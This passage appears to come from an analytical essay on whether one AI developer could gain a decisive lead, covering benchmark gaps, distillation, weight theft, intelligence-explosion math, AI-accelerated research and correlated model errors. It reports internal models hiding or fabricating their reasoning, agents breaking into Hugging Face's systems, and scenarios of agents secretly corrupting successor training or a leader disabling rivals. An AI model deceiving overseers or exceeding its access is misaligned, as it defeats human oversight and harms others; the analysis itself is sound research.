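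| Meta | Muse Spark | April 2026 | 154.6 | GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 153.2 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 152.7 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 |

OpenAI and Anthropic were level, and the others were at least six points behind. The margins of error are several points wide, so the order of the lower four is uncertain. A developer can fall behind quickly. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was two weeks behind the best models when it came out, but four months later Google still had nothing better in the table.

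By the end of the year, Anthropic was ahead on another index. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), by the machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka, used the Progress Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, on which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led all public models on December 3.

### How far open-weight models trail

Researchers measure how far an open-weight model lags by finding when closed models first reached the same level. Epoch AI does this for every day of a period, using the best open-weight model available that day. Because the scores are uncertain, it recalculates the index many times from random samples of the test results. It treats an open model as level with a closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of these recalculations.

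Raschka counts back from the day a model's weights became public to the first closed model with the same score. Another method is to record, for individual tests, when open and closed models first passed each threshold, such as 50% or 55% correct.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures only cybersecurity skills. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its researchers tested models on 70 short tasks and in simulated company networks, where a model has to complete a long series of steps by itself. Epoch AI has a separate cybersecurity index, and its research overview, *Open-weight models*, lists the result from October 2026.

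| Measure | Models or period | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general index | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, general index | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, cybersecurity | open models from January to September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| AISI, cybersecurity | open models from April to June 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, cybersecurity index | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
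| Raschka, Artificial Analysis index | December 3, 2026 | 93 days |
| Thresholds on nine public tests | 2026 | 4–6 months |
| Thresholds on eight private tests | 2026 | 8–10 months |

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as catching up. Epoch's estimate of the lag would rise from four months to six if it required the open model to score higher, instead of accepting a plausible tie. The gap in scores suggests that six months is closer to the truth. Open-weight models were on average 8 points behind, which is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

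The gap also depends on the date it is measured. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights became public on November 4 and 93 days behind on December 3, because the gap grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. A model that comes out two months behind and stays the best for two months is three months behind on average. The gap at release also varies a lot. Raschka found 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model in December.

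The largest difference in the table is between public and private tests. Anyone can read a public test's questions, so developers can train for it, and open-weight developers may do this more. Epoch acknowledges that its estimate is probably too low for this reason. Private tests may make the gap look larger than it is, because testers often run open models through outside providers to keep the questions secret, and a faulty setup there can lower a model's score unnoticed.

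The gap also depends on the skill being tested. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did as well on AISI's short tasks as the best models from four months before. But in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model that was almost seven months older. AISI considers the simulation result weaker evidence, because it has few such simulations and can't tell whether a model failed at one particular step or is generally bad at following a long plan. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI, found GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months old.

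On cybersecurity, CAISI found that the open-weight model matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months old, so the same model can be four, six or seven months behind depending on the test. CAISI also judged it significantly less capable at cybersecurity than the strongest closed American models of the time. AISI had seen unusually large jumps in April 2026 from two closed models, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and warned that its result did not predict whether open models would match them. Epoch's longer gap in October may mean that open models were slow to catch up, but Epoch and AISI use different tests.

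All these methods give the age of closed models that open ones have already matched. Nobody can yet know how long today's best closed model will stay ahead.

### The United States and China

Epoch AI compared the best American and Chinese models from 2023 to late 2025. Chinese models were 7 months behind on average, and the gap ranged from 4 to 14 months. The longest gap was for GPT-4, which no Chinese model surpassed until May 2024.

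Epoch found a gap of seven months for China and only three for open-weight models, even though nearly all leading Chinese models in that period had open weights. One reason is that Meta, an American company, released some of the best open-weight models in the early years. The other is that in the China comparison, Epoch required a Chinese model to come within one point of the American one, which is stricter than its test for a plausible tie.

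### Why followers catch up

Developers who trail the leaders can copy what already works. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), the researcher Anson Ho asked whether developers with a tenth of the leaders' computing power could compete with them. Within months of OpenAI releasing o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several companies had their own versions. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. In both cases the developer had published few details, but others knew that the goal was achievable and worth the effort. Researchers also talk to each other and take their knowledge with them when they change jobs.

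Ho doubted that copying could make up for a tenfold difference in computing power. Even a company that understood a new method immediately might need three months to train a model with it, while the leader kept improving. Leaders copy as well, especially from developers who publish their work. They also attract staff more easily, since junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for prices.

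Distillation favors followers more clearly, because the leader has no stronger model to learn from. DeepSeek used the outputs of its R1 model to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family. On a set of difficult competition math problems, R1 solved 79.8%, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion solved 28.9%. About 4 billion tokens of output are enough to distill R1, and the Chinese company MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude.

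Ho guessed that distillation cuts the computing power a follower needs by several times, though probably not tenfold. Distilled models may do well on particular tests and worse elsewhere, and their developers still have to build a system for trial-and-error training if they want strong reasoning. Leaders can also deny followers access to their best models by keeping them private or offering them only to selected customers.

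Distillation has become a subject of political dispute. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, The Next Web reported. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique during talks in July. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of use restrict using it to build competing models.

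The two sides also disagree about how much distillation matters. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Ho's estimate fits the second account better, because a severalfold saving would explain only part of a tenfold difference.

Individual accusations of distillation are hard to prove. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment. Anthropic released Opus 4.8 less than three weeks before GLM-5.2 appeared, so Z.ai would have had little time to distill it.

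Stealing a model's weights would be faster than any of this, and the thief would avoid paying for training. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), an essay in AI Frontiers by the researchers Ashwin Acharya and Oscar Delaney, lists several security failures at AI companies. In 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and learned how its researchers design models. In July 2025, a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. Both cases suggest that a determined state could steal weights, though no weights were stolen in either. Google had matched its protection of Gemini 2.5 to the second of RAND's five security levels, and only the fifth is meant to stop the world's best attackers.

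Finally, reaching a given level of capability takes less and less computing power. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about 10^25 arithmetic operations to train V4-Pro in 2026, roughly half of what OpenAI used for GPT-4 three years earlier, yet V4-Pro scores 24 points higher. It also nearly matches GPT-5, which took about seven times as much computing power as V4-Pro by Epoch's more speculative estimate. The same trend gives ordinary users access to strong models. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models of a year earlier, or even more recent ones.

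### Equal scores, unequal computing power

Two developers can have equally capable models and very different resources. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and OpenAI spent even more. A developer with a tenth of the chips can run only about a tenth as many copies of a similar model. If AI systems ever had to hold one another in check, as they do in the coalition argument, the number of copies could matter more than a few points on a test.

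Computing power also affects who will have the best model next year. AI companies use most of their computing power for experiments, so a company with more of it can try more ideas. Some inventions also help more as models get larger, including the transformer, the design on which modern language models are based.

Ho thought the gap in computing power between American and Chinese companies had probably stayed about the same, which would explain why the gap in ability had too. He doubted that Chinese companies would catch up much in the next two or three years. American companies are building enormous data centers, while export controls limit the chips that Chinese companies can buy. Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai, has said that the gap may be widening. Chinese companies already rent or smuggle some foreign chips, and China could eventually make better chips of its own. The leading companies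 may also gain from running more AI researchers than their competitors can.

### Models that outsiders cannot test

All the gaps above concern models that outsiders can use. Developers usually keep a new model internal for months while they test and adjust it. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, put the lead of these internal models at about two months in early 2026. *How useful is the information you get*, published by the nonprofit Redwood Research, guesses that private information from an AI company is worth about as much as seeing the semi-public information from 2.5 months in the future. This second figure is about knowledge rather than the models' ability.

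If the leading developers' internal models were two months ahead of their public ones, an open-weight model four months behind the public leaders would be about six months behind the best internal models, unless its developer also had a better unreleased model. The gap between OpenAI and Anthropic would stay the same if both held back models for equally long. If only one of them did, public scores would not show the resulting lead at all.

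The internal lead may have grown since then. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article, draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They described the unreleased models as far more powerful than the public ones, and many employees no longer believe that the companies can release them safely. Some mathematical results support the claim that the unreleased models are more powerful. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce hundreds of other proofs. These results show an impressive lead in mathematics, but they don't show how many months ahead the unreleased models are.

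Acharya and Delaney expected the gap between internal and released models to widen because a model that speeds up AI research is worth more to its developer when competitors don't have it. They noted that this would also make theft more attractive. A released model is already months old, so a country that wanted to catch up with the leading developers would have to steal an internal one.

In December 2026, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel's *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* gave further reasons a company might hold back its best models. Releasing a model takes a lot of work that doesn't advance AI research, such as building safeguards and a user interface, dealing with lawyers and cloud providers, and training the model for tasks like making slides. Releases could also become unpopular if each one threatens more jobs, and a government might respond with restrictions.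 The income from selling today's model looks small to a company that expects far more from being first to superintelligence. Patel added that once progress speeds up, the same delay before release means a larger gap in ability between internal and public models.

### Patel's proposal

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just proposed a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before a company may use a new model to help develop a more capable one. Patel wanted to add a requirement that the model be publicly available for at least 90 days before it could help build its successor.

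Companies could still take as long as they needed to make a model safe before releasing it, and they could keep some models internal if they didn't use them to build others. Patel also suggested that the public version might refuse to do advanced AI research, so that foreign competitors couldn't use it to get ahead during the wait. He hoped the rule would help developers find and fix alignment problems, show governments and the public what AI can do, and keep one company from gaining too much power.

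Patel answered the objection that some models may be too dangerous to release by saying that such a model is even more dangerous when it builds its own successor. He compared keeping it inside the company to deciding that a dog is too dangerous for the park and leaving it at home with a baby. If a company's monitoring can't catch a user making a biological weapon, he argued, it also can't catch a group of AI agents secretly corrupting the next model's training.

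This answer is more convincing for misaligned models than for obedient ones. A model that does whatever its user wants would be much more dangerous in the hands of millions of strangers than in the hands of a few trusted researchers, so keeping it internal reduces one serious risk. But the company would have to know that the model is obedient, and people told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or invent a misleading version of it. An Anthropic spokesperson also told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

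The rule would limit each company to about four generations of self-built models a year and give competitors at least three months to study each generation and distill from it. It would also let outsiders measure every model that a company uses to build another. This depends on someone being able to check how companies use their internal models, and on the rule applying to every developer near the frontier.

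### What is left of the five premises

The measurements count most clearly against the premise that one project gets far ahead. OpenAI has led for long periods since 2024, but by small margins, and companies with a tenth of the leaders' resources have stayed within a year of them. The premise that no comparable system exists is also false for the public models of 2026, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's had almost identical scores in June. However, most other developers have weaker models, and many have far fewer computers to run them on.

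Neither result rules out the original scenario, because its supporters' argument never depended on a large initial lead. Yudkowsky thought that a rival only seven days behind could be too late to catch up once self-improvement began. A gap of two or three months is long by that standard, and would be short only if a takeoff lasted for years.

The assumption that superintelligence would be developed in secret has proved partly wrong. The companies trying to build it are well known, and their methods spread within months. But they now keep their best models internal, and the public learns about these models from journalists and mathematical proofs.

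Benchmarks can't show whether AI ability could jump from human level to far beyond it within weeks. Scores have risen over months and years while people still directed the research, and they might rise much faster if AI took over the research. Benchmarks measure only what a model can do, so they also can't show whose side a million copies of it would take or whether they would act as one agent.

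## Whether a short lead could grow into a decisive one

Two AI companies could stay a fixed time apart while the gap between their models' capabilities grew enormously, just as the distance between Kokotajlo's two cars on the highway grows when both speed up. How much the gap would grow depends on how quickly software improves once AI does the research.

### Two companies on the same curve

Suppose a leader and a follower improve their software along the same curve, with the follower always a fixed time behind. The software doubling time is how long AI research takes to double what a developer can do with a fixed amount of computing power. If the doubling time never changes, the leader's advantage doesn't change either:

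leader's ability ÷ follower's ability = 2^(lead time ÷ doubling time)

For a lead of two months, this gives:

| Software doubles every | Doublings in two months | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| four months | 0.5 | 1.4 times |
| month | 2 | 4 times |
| week | 8.7 | about 400 times |

A 1.4-fold advantage is like having 40% more chips than a rival with equally good software. Some of today's competitors differ by far more than that in computing power. With weekly doublings, the follower would need about 400 times as many chips as the leader to keep up, more than any company could buy.

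The lead is two months in every row. So two people who agree about how close the race is today can still disagree about whether the lead is dangerous, because they expect different doubling times.

### When doublings get shorter or longer

Once AI does the research, better AI would speed up research and shorten the doubling time. But researchers find the easy improvements first, so each further doubling takes more work, which would lengthen the doubling time. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, asked which effect is stronger if the number of chips stays fixed.

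Whether a short lead could grow into a decisive one depends on the returns to software research, which researchers write as *r*. This is the number of times software doubles in quality when the total research effort so far doubles. If *r* is 2, doubling the total effort makes the software four times as good, but if *r* is 0.5, the total effort has to quadruple to make the software twice as good.

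Assume that AI does all the research and that doubling the software doubles the speed of research. Each doubling of the software then takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before, but the work goes twice as fast. So

length of the next doubling ÷ length of the last one = 2^(1/r − 1)

At *r* = 1 the two forces cancel and the doubling time stays constant. Below 1 each doubling takes longer than the last, and above 1 each takes less time. The following table shows what happens to a two-month lead if the first doubling takes four months:

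| *r* | First four doublings, in months | Advantage after 1 doubling | After 4 doublings | After 8 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4, 8, 16, 32 | 1.33 | 1.03 | 1.002 |
| 1 | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 1.2 | 4, 3.6, 3.2, 2.8 | 1.43 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 4, 2.8, 2, 1.4 | 1.46 | 2.5 | 11 |

With *r* at 0.5, the lead becomes worthless, and eight doublings would take 85 years. With *r* at 2, the leader completes eight doublings in less than 13 months and twelve in 13.4 months, when its advantage is more than 100. The equation gives infinite ability after 13.7 months, so it must stop being accurate before then.

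Most discussion is about whether *r* is above 1, but a value slightly above 1 would not produce a quick breakaway. At an *r* of 1.2, a two-month lead would give the leader only a 2.2-fold advantage after almost two years. The initial speed of progress also matters. Eth and Davidson argue that soon after AI can do all of AI research, developers could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones, so progress would speed up immediately. If that cut the first doubling from four months to one, the same lead and the same *r* would produce about a 14-fold advantage after eight doublings, which would take less than six months.

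### Estimates of the returns

To estimate *r*, researchers compare how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Eth and Davidson used image recognition as one example. In 2017, programs could match the results of 2012 with 1/18 of the computing power, so their efficiency had doubled about every 15 months. If research effort doubled every 20 months over the same period, *r* would be 20 ÷ 15, or about 1.3. If it doubled every ten months, *r* would be about 0.7. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how researchers count research effort.

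Eth and Davidson measured effort by the number of human researchers. After looking at several areas of machine learning and computer science, they concluded that software has probably improved faster than effort has grown. This would put *r* above 1, enough for progress to keep accelerating.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* reaches a more tentative conclusion. It estimates *r* for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). Much of the probability lies above 1, but the estimates are very uncertain and fall on both sides of it. The essay attributes this uncertainty to poor measures of both effort and progress. Past data also can't show whether *r* will stay the same. It could fall as the best remaining ideas run out, and progress that accelerated at first would then slow down.

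### Limits from chips and training time

The calculation above assumes that research speeds up in proportion to the ability of the AI doing it. But researchers also need chips to test their ideas. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt uses a formula that includes both:

speed of software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45

With a fixed number of chips, ten times as much labor makes progress only 3.5 times as fast, and a hundred times as much labor makes it about 13 times as fast. Doubling the software would then speed up research by a factor of about 1.5 instead of 2, and *r* would have to be above 1.8 for each doubling to take less time than the last. Values of *r* between 1 and 1.8, which look dangerous in the simple model, would lead to a slowdown.

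Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need, as they have in the past. If every doubling of the software halved the compute needed for an experiment, the threshold would go back to 1. It seems more likely to lie somewhere in between, because some inventions help large models more than small ones, so researchers can't test all of their ideas on small models.

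Training time is a separate obstacle, because developers need months to train each new generation of models. Suppose every generation takes three months and the leader is two months ahead. The leader is then one generation ahead for two months out of every three, and level with the follower for the third. It never gets two generations ahead, so its advantage depends on how much a single generation adds. But developers could shorten training runs with more efficient algorithms, and they can improve the software around a finished model without retraining it. Eth and Davidson think the need for chips and training time would slow an intelligence explosion but might not prevent it.

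### What the model leaves out

The model treats the follower's delay as constant. But as Kokotajlo realized, the delay gets shorter if AI also speeds up the follower's own discoveries. A follower that learns by distilling released models, however, has to wait for a release, and faster research inside the leading company does not shorten that wait.

Unequal computing power matters even more, because it can separate two companies that start with equally good software. Suppose *r* is 1, the leader's software doubles every month, and its rival has half as many chips for both running AI researchers and testing their ideas. The rival's software then doubles every two months. After six months the leader has improved 64-fold and the rival eightfold, so the leader is eight times ahead without a head start or any acceleration. With *r* at 0.5, the same difference in chips would give the leader at most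 a roughly twofold advantage. In either case, a follower with more chips would overtake the leader.

Whether a lead grows also depends on what drives progress. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, expect an explosion in software alone to concentrate power in one company or country. They expect a "full-stack" explosion, in which AI also designs and manufactures the chips, to spread power more widely, because many countries and industries would take part.

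A large software advantage may not last, either. If progress eventually reaches a ceiling, the follower gets there two months after the leader and the advantage disappears. The leader would have to use its advantage before then, for instance by disabling its rivals. That would be difficult if, as Davidson expects, building the physical means for a takeover takes years.

Leaders can also lose time. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in the summer of 2026, the company paused reinforcement learning on its newest models intended for release. The pause lasted two weeks, about a quarter of a two-month lead.

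### How much AI already speeds up AI research

In 2026, two of the leading companies published detailed figures about their own use of AI in research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* appeared in June, and OpenAI's account of its research organization followed in September. Their figures measure very different things:

| What the company measured | Result | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
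| Code that a typical Anthropic engineer adds per day | 8 times as much in spring 2026 as in 2024 | Whether the code is good or useful |
| Output according to Anthropic's research staff | About 4 times as much as without AI, in March 2026 | How well people can judge this |
| How much faster Claude can make a small training program run | 52 times in April 2026, 3 times in May 2025 | Any choice of goal |
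| Running time of OpenAI's research agents | 3.1 workdays per human workday in mid-August 2026 | What the agents achieve in that time |

Anthropic itself wrote that the amount of code almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, and that the staff estimates were probably somewhat too high. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, had criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, wording and broad answer categories. METR has also found that people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up.

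The training-program test is more objective. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the same program run four times as fast, so Claude is now far better than people at this task. But Anthropic set the goal and the measure of success in advance, and the program left a lot of room for improvement, so the result is very different from speeding up a real training run 52-fold.

OpenAI's figure of 3.1 workdays measures how long agents ran, so an agent that spends a night on a dead end adds as much to the total as one that spends it making a discovery. The figure does show how quickly the work is changing, since agents' total running time was below humans' total working time until June. Researchers also ran more experiments per person in August than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, but they had many more chips to run them on. OpenAI doesn't expect overall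 progress to grow as fast as these figures.

The main reason is that the slowest part of a process limits its overall speed. If AI does 80% of the work ten times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job takes 28% of the original time, which is about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did its 80% instantly, the job would be only five times as fast. Anthropic already has this problem, because its engineers can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

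Choosing what to work on is another slow part. High-level planning still made up a tiny share of what OpenAI's agents wrote. Anthropic tested Claude's judgment on 129 moments from real work in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn. Claude saw only what had happened before the mistake and suggested what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, preferred this suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, Claude did better only about 20% of the time. Claude can therefore help researchers avoid mistakes, but in early 2026 it seldom improved on their good decisions.

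Agents did much better when people defined the problem. Anthropic gave a group of agents an open question in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result. The agents closed 97%, using a combined 800 hours of running time and about $18,000 of computing. They designed all the experiments, but people had chosen the question and the scoring method. The solution also did not transfer cleanly to the large models that Anthropic sells.

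### An outside estimate of faster progress

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes closest to measuring progress itself. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees, and studied data including scores for unreleased models. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, scores had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for this estimate. METR would not have been surprised if the true value were about 1.3 or 3.

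The estimate also varies with the method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other ways of analyzing the benchmarks give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which real research often lacks.

Researchers may have to work about ten times as fast to make AI progress twice as fast, so a doubling is compatible with the larger figures for code and staff output. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much labor must speed up to produce that doubling. Progress comes from training on more chips as well as from better software. If training power grows as before, software has to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra then assumed that labor and computing power for experiments matter equally, which means labor has to speed up by the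 square of that number, or four to nine times. Because faster research also uses up easy ideas sooner, she guessed that the current speed-up in labor is about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold.

It is less clear how much of the acceleration comes from AI. METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of it and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year. Readers can't check either judgment properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers", so it apparently believes it has methods its rivals don't know about and could use.

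In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) thinks AI deserves less than half of the credit for the acceleration. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a good reason to give them more chips for experiments. Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's formula, in which software progress doubles if labor alone grows 3.5-fold or if labor and chips both double. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the acceleration, but that conclusion does not cover chips for experiments. If Tadepalli is right, a rival could match much of Anthropic's acceleration by buying chips, without having an equally good AI researcher.

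New training methods can also speed up progress without AI doing the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress accelerated on three of four measures at about the time developers began training models to reason before answering. The fourth measure, a set of programming tasks with only five attempts and no outside tools, showed a steady trend. Such an advance can help every developer that adopts it, and its effect may fade once developers have used it fully.

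Cotra thinks the acceleration could reinforce itself, and that a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts real progress several months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027* ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement). But extrapolating from one year of faster progress assumes that the returns stay high, which a single year can't show. In the simple model, a sudden large speedup in research looks similar at first whether *r* is 0.9 or 1.2.

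### Whether leads have widened so far

No lasting gap has opened in public between the two leading companies, Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic made an unusually large jump in the spring of 2026. *Over eight months of progress in two* estimates that Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person 87 hours, compared with about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two months earlier. The estimate extrapolates from an index, and METR's own tests could confirm only that Mythos Preview managed at least 16 hours. The two companies' best public models were level in June. If being ahead already gave a company a strong enough advantage in AI research, a jump like Anthropic's should have left OpenAI further and further behind.

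The lead over other developers has probably grown. The average lag of open-weight models grew only from about three months to four, but models now improve more each month. When METR included other developers' models in its analysis, it found that scores were rising 1.4 times as fast as before. At that rate, four months of progress equal 5.6 months at the old pace, or 7.6 months using Anthropic's rate of 1.9. The gap in ability may therefore have roughly doubled.

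The leaders' larger supply of chips could widen the gap by itself, so AI research may not be the cause. The difference between 1.9 and 1.4 also doesn't prove that Anthropic has accelerated more than its rivals. Bot Mutiny reports that METR thought Anthropic's earlier scores might be too low, which would exaggerate the company's acceleration, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

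Any breakaway would probably begin with models that the public can't use. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's public models alone could suggest a single jump at Mythos and otherwise normal progress, whereas the scores of its internal models make a continuing acceleration much clearer. OpenAI's agents have taken on more research too, so its internal models may be improving just as quickly. But METR assessed only Anthropic, so its estimate can't show which company is accelerating more.

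## Whether models from different developers fail alike and cooperate

Having several developers protects people only if their systems don't all go wrong together. Suppose again that five developers each have a 20% chance of producing a misaligned system. The overall danger depends on whether the causes are connected:

| | At least one is misaligned | Three or more are | All five are |
|---|---|---|---|
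| The causes are unrelated | 67% | 6% | 0.03% |
| There is an even chance that one common cause decides for all | 44% | 13% | 10% |
| One common cause decides for all | 20% | 20% | 20% |

If each of the five systems has a 20% chance of being misaligned and the causes are unrelated, the chance that at least one is misaligned is 1 − 0.8^5, and the chance that all five are is 0.2^5. The middle row is the average of the other two.

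If a single misaligned system is enough to cause a catastrophe, the danger depends on the chance that at least one exists, and that chance is higher when systems fail independently. If sound systems can contain a misaligned one, people are in the most danger when every system is misaligned, which a common cause makes much more likely. Going from unrelated causes to an even chance of a common one lowers the chance of at least one misaligned system by a third, but it makes five misaligned systems about 300 times as likely. With ten developers in the middle row, the chance that all are misaligned would still be 10%, and the chance that at least one is would rise to 55%.

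Nobody can directly measure the chance of a common cause, so researchers have studied whether models make the same errors, whether they have the same aims, and whether they work together. Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others, though people often treat them as one. Two honest models can overlook the same flaw in a design. Two models that each want a high rating for themselves have the same kind of aim but no reason to help each other. Two models with different aims, such as the makers of paperclips and staples in Yudkowsky's example, can still make a deal. The largest studies are about errors rather than the aims covered in the table.

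### Making the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, pairs did so 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would match a third of the time. On another set of 12,032 questions, most of them with ten options, pairs drawn from 349 models chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

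The 60% covers only questions that both models get wrong. On most of these they give the same wrong answer, so comparing their answers wouldn't reveal the mistake. It is not the share of one model's errors that another model also makes. Models with nothing in common can also agree more often than random choice would predict, if one wrong option is more tempting than the others. And if the answer key is wrong, good models will agree on the right answer and appear to share an error.

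Models from the same company agreed more often, but among the 71 models, accuracy mattered more. Sharing a company added about 2 percentage points to the agreement rate, while two models that were both one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 14 points more often. Among the 349 models, the same difference in accuracy added only 5 points, less than sharing a company (7 points) or a base architecture (8 points).

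Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that better models make more similar mistakes. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions even if they have nothing in common, so accurate models always look somewhat alike. To correct for this, they measured how far agreement exceeds chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement by chance)

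A score of 0 means two models agree no more than chance would predict, and 1 means they agree completely. Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, especially among models trained to follow instructions.

Similar mistakes are a problem for anyone who uses one model to check another. Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge, without an answer key, whether other models' written answers were correct. All nine gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for differences in accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, accepted 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from a Llama model, although the small Qwen model had scored lower on a multiple-choice version of the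 questions (41%, compared with 51% for the Llama model).

If a checker misses 10% of the flaws in a design, three such checkers that make independent errors would together miss only 0.1%. But if half of each checker's misses come from a blind spot that all models share, adding more checkers can't bring the miss rate below 5%. Drexler's plan to use many different critics therefore needs critics with different blind spots, and choosing models from different companies may not be enough to ensure that.

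Most of the models in these two studies date from 2024 or earlier. The studies also measure what models know, which is weak evidence about what they would try to do, since two models can make the same mistake in chemistry but have different aims.

### Giving the same answers

Models also resemble each other on open-ended requests, which have no wrong answer. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 such requests, collecting 50 answers to each request from every model. It compared the answers by converting each one into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The average similarity between the answers of different models was 71% to 82%. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used several of the same phrases to advertise a phone case.

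Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that these figures need a better comparison. Jiang and colleagues had compared them with answers to unrelated requests, which have almost nothing in common. Schaeffer and colleagues found that when answers to the same request expressed different ideas, half of the pairs were still at least 70% similar. The lower end of the original range is therefore about what one would expect from models with different ideas.

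Part of the effect remained. Pairs of answers in the original data exceeded 80% similarity two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the 750 answers compared it to a river. Neither study collected answers from people, who may also favor that comparison. Changing the prompt reliably produced more varied answers, so the models are capable of more variety than they show by default.

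### Where the similarity comes from

Developers use similar methods and train their models on much of the same public text, and increasingly on text written by other models. Jiang and colleagues considered shared data and model-written text plausible causes of the similarities between models, but they couldn't test this because companies keep their training details secret. Some models may be connected in ways outsiders can't see. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions both missed, though neither company has publicly described a link between the two models.

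A flaw in a shared training method, the common cause in the 20% example, would remain even if developers trained on different text or used different architectures. Goel and colleagues found early signs that an unusual architecture may not make a model's errors much more distinct from other models' errors.

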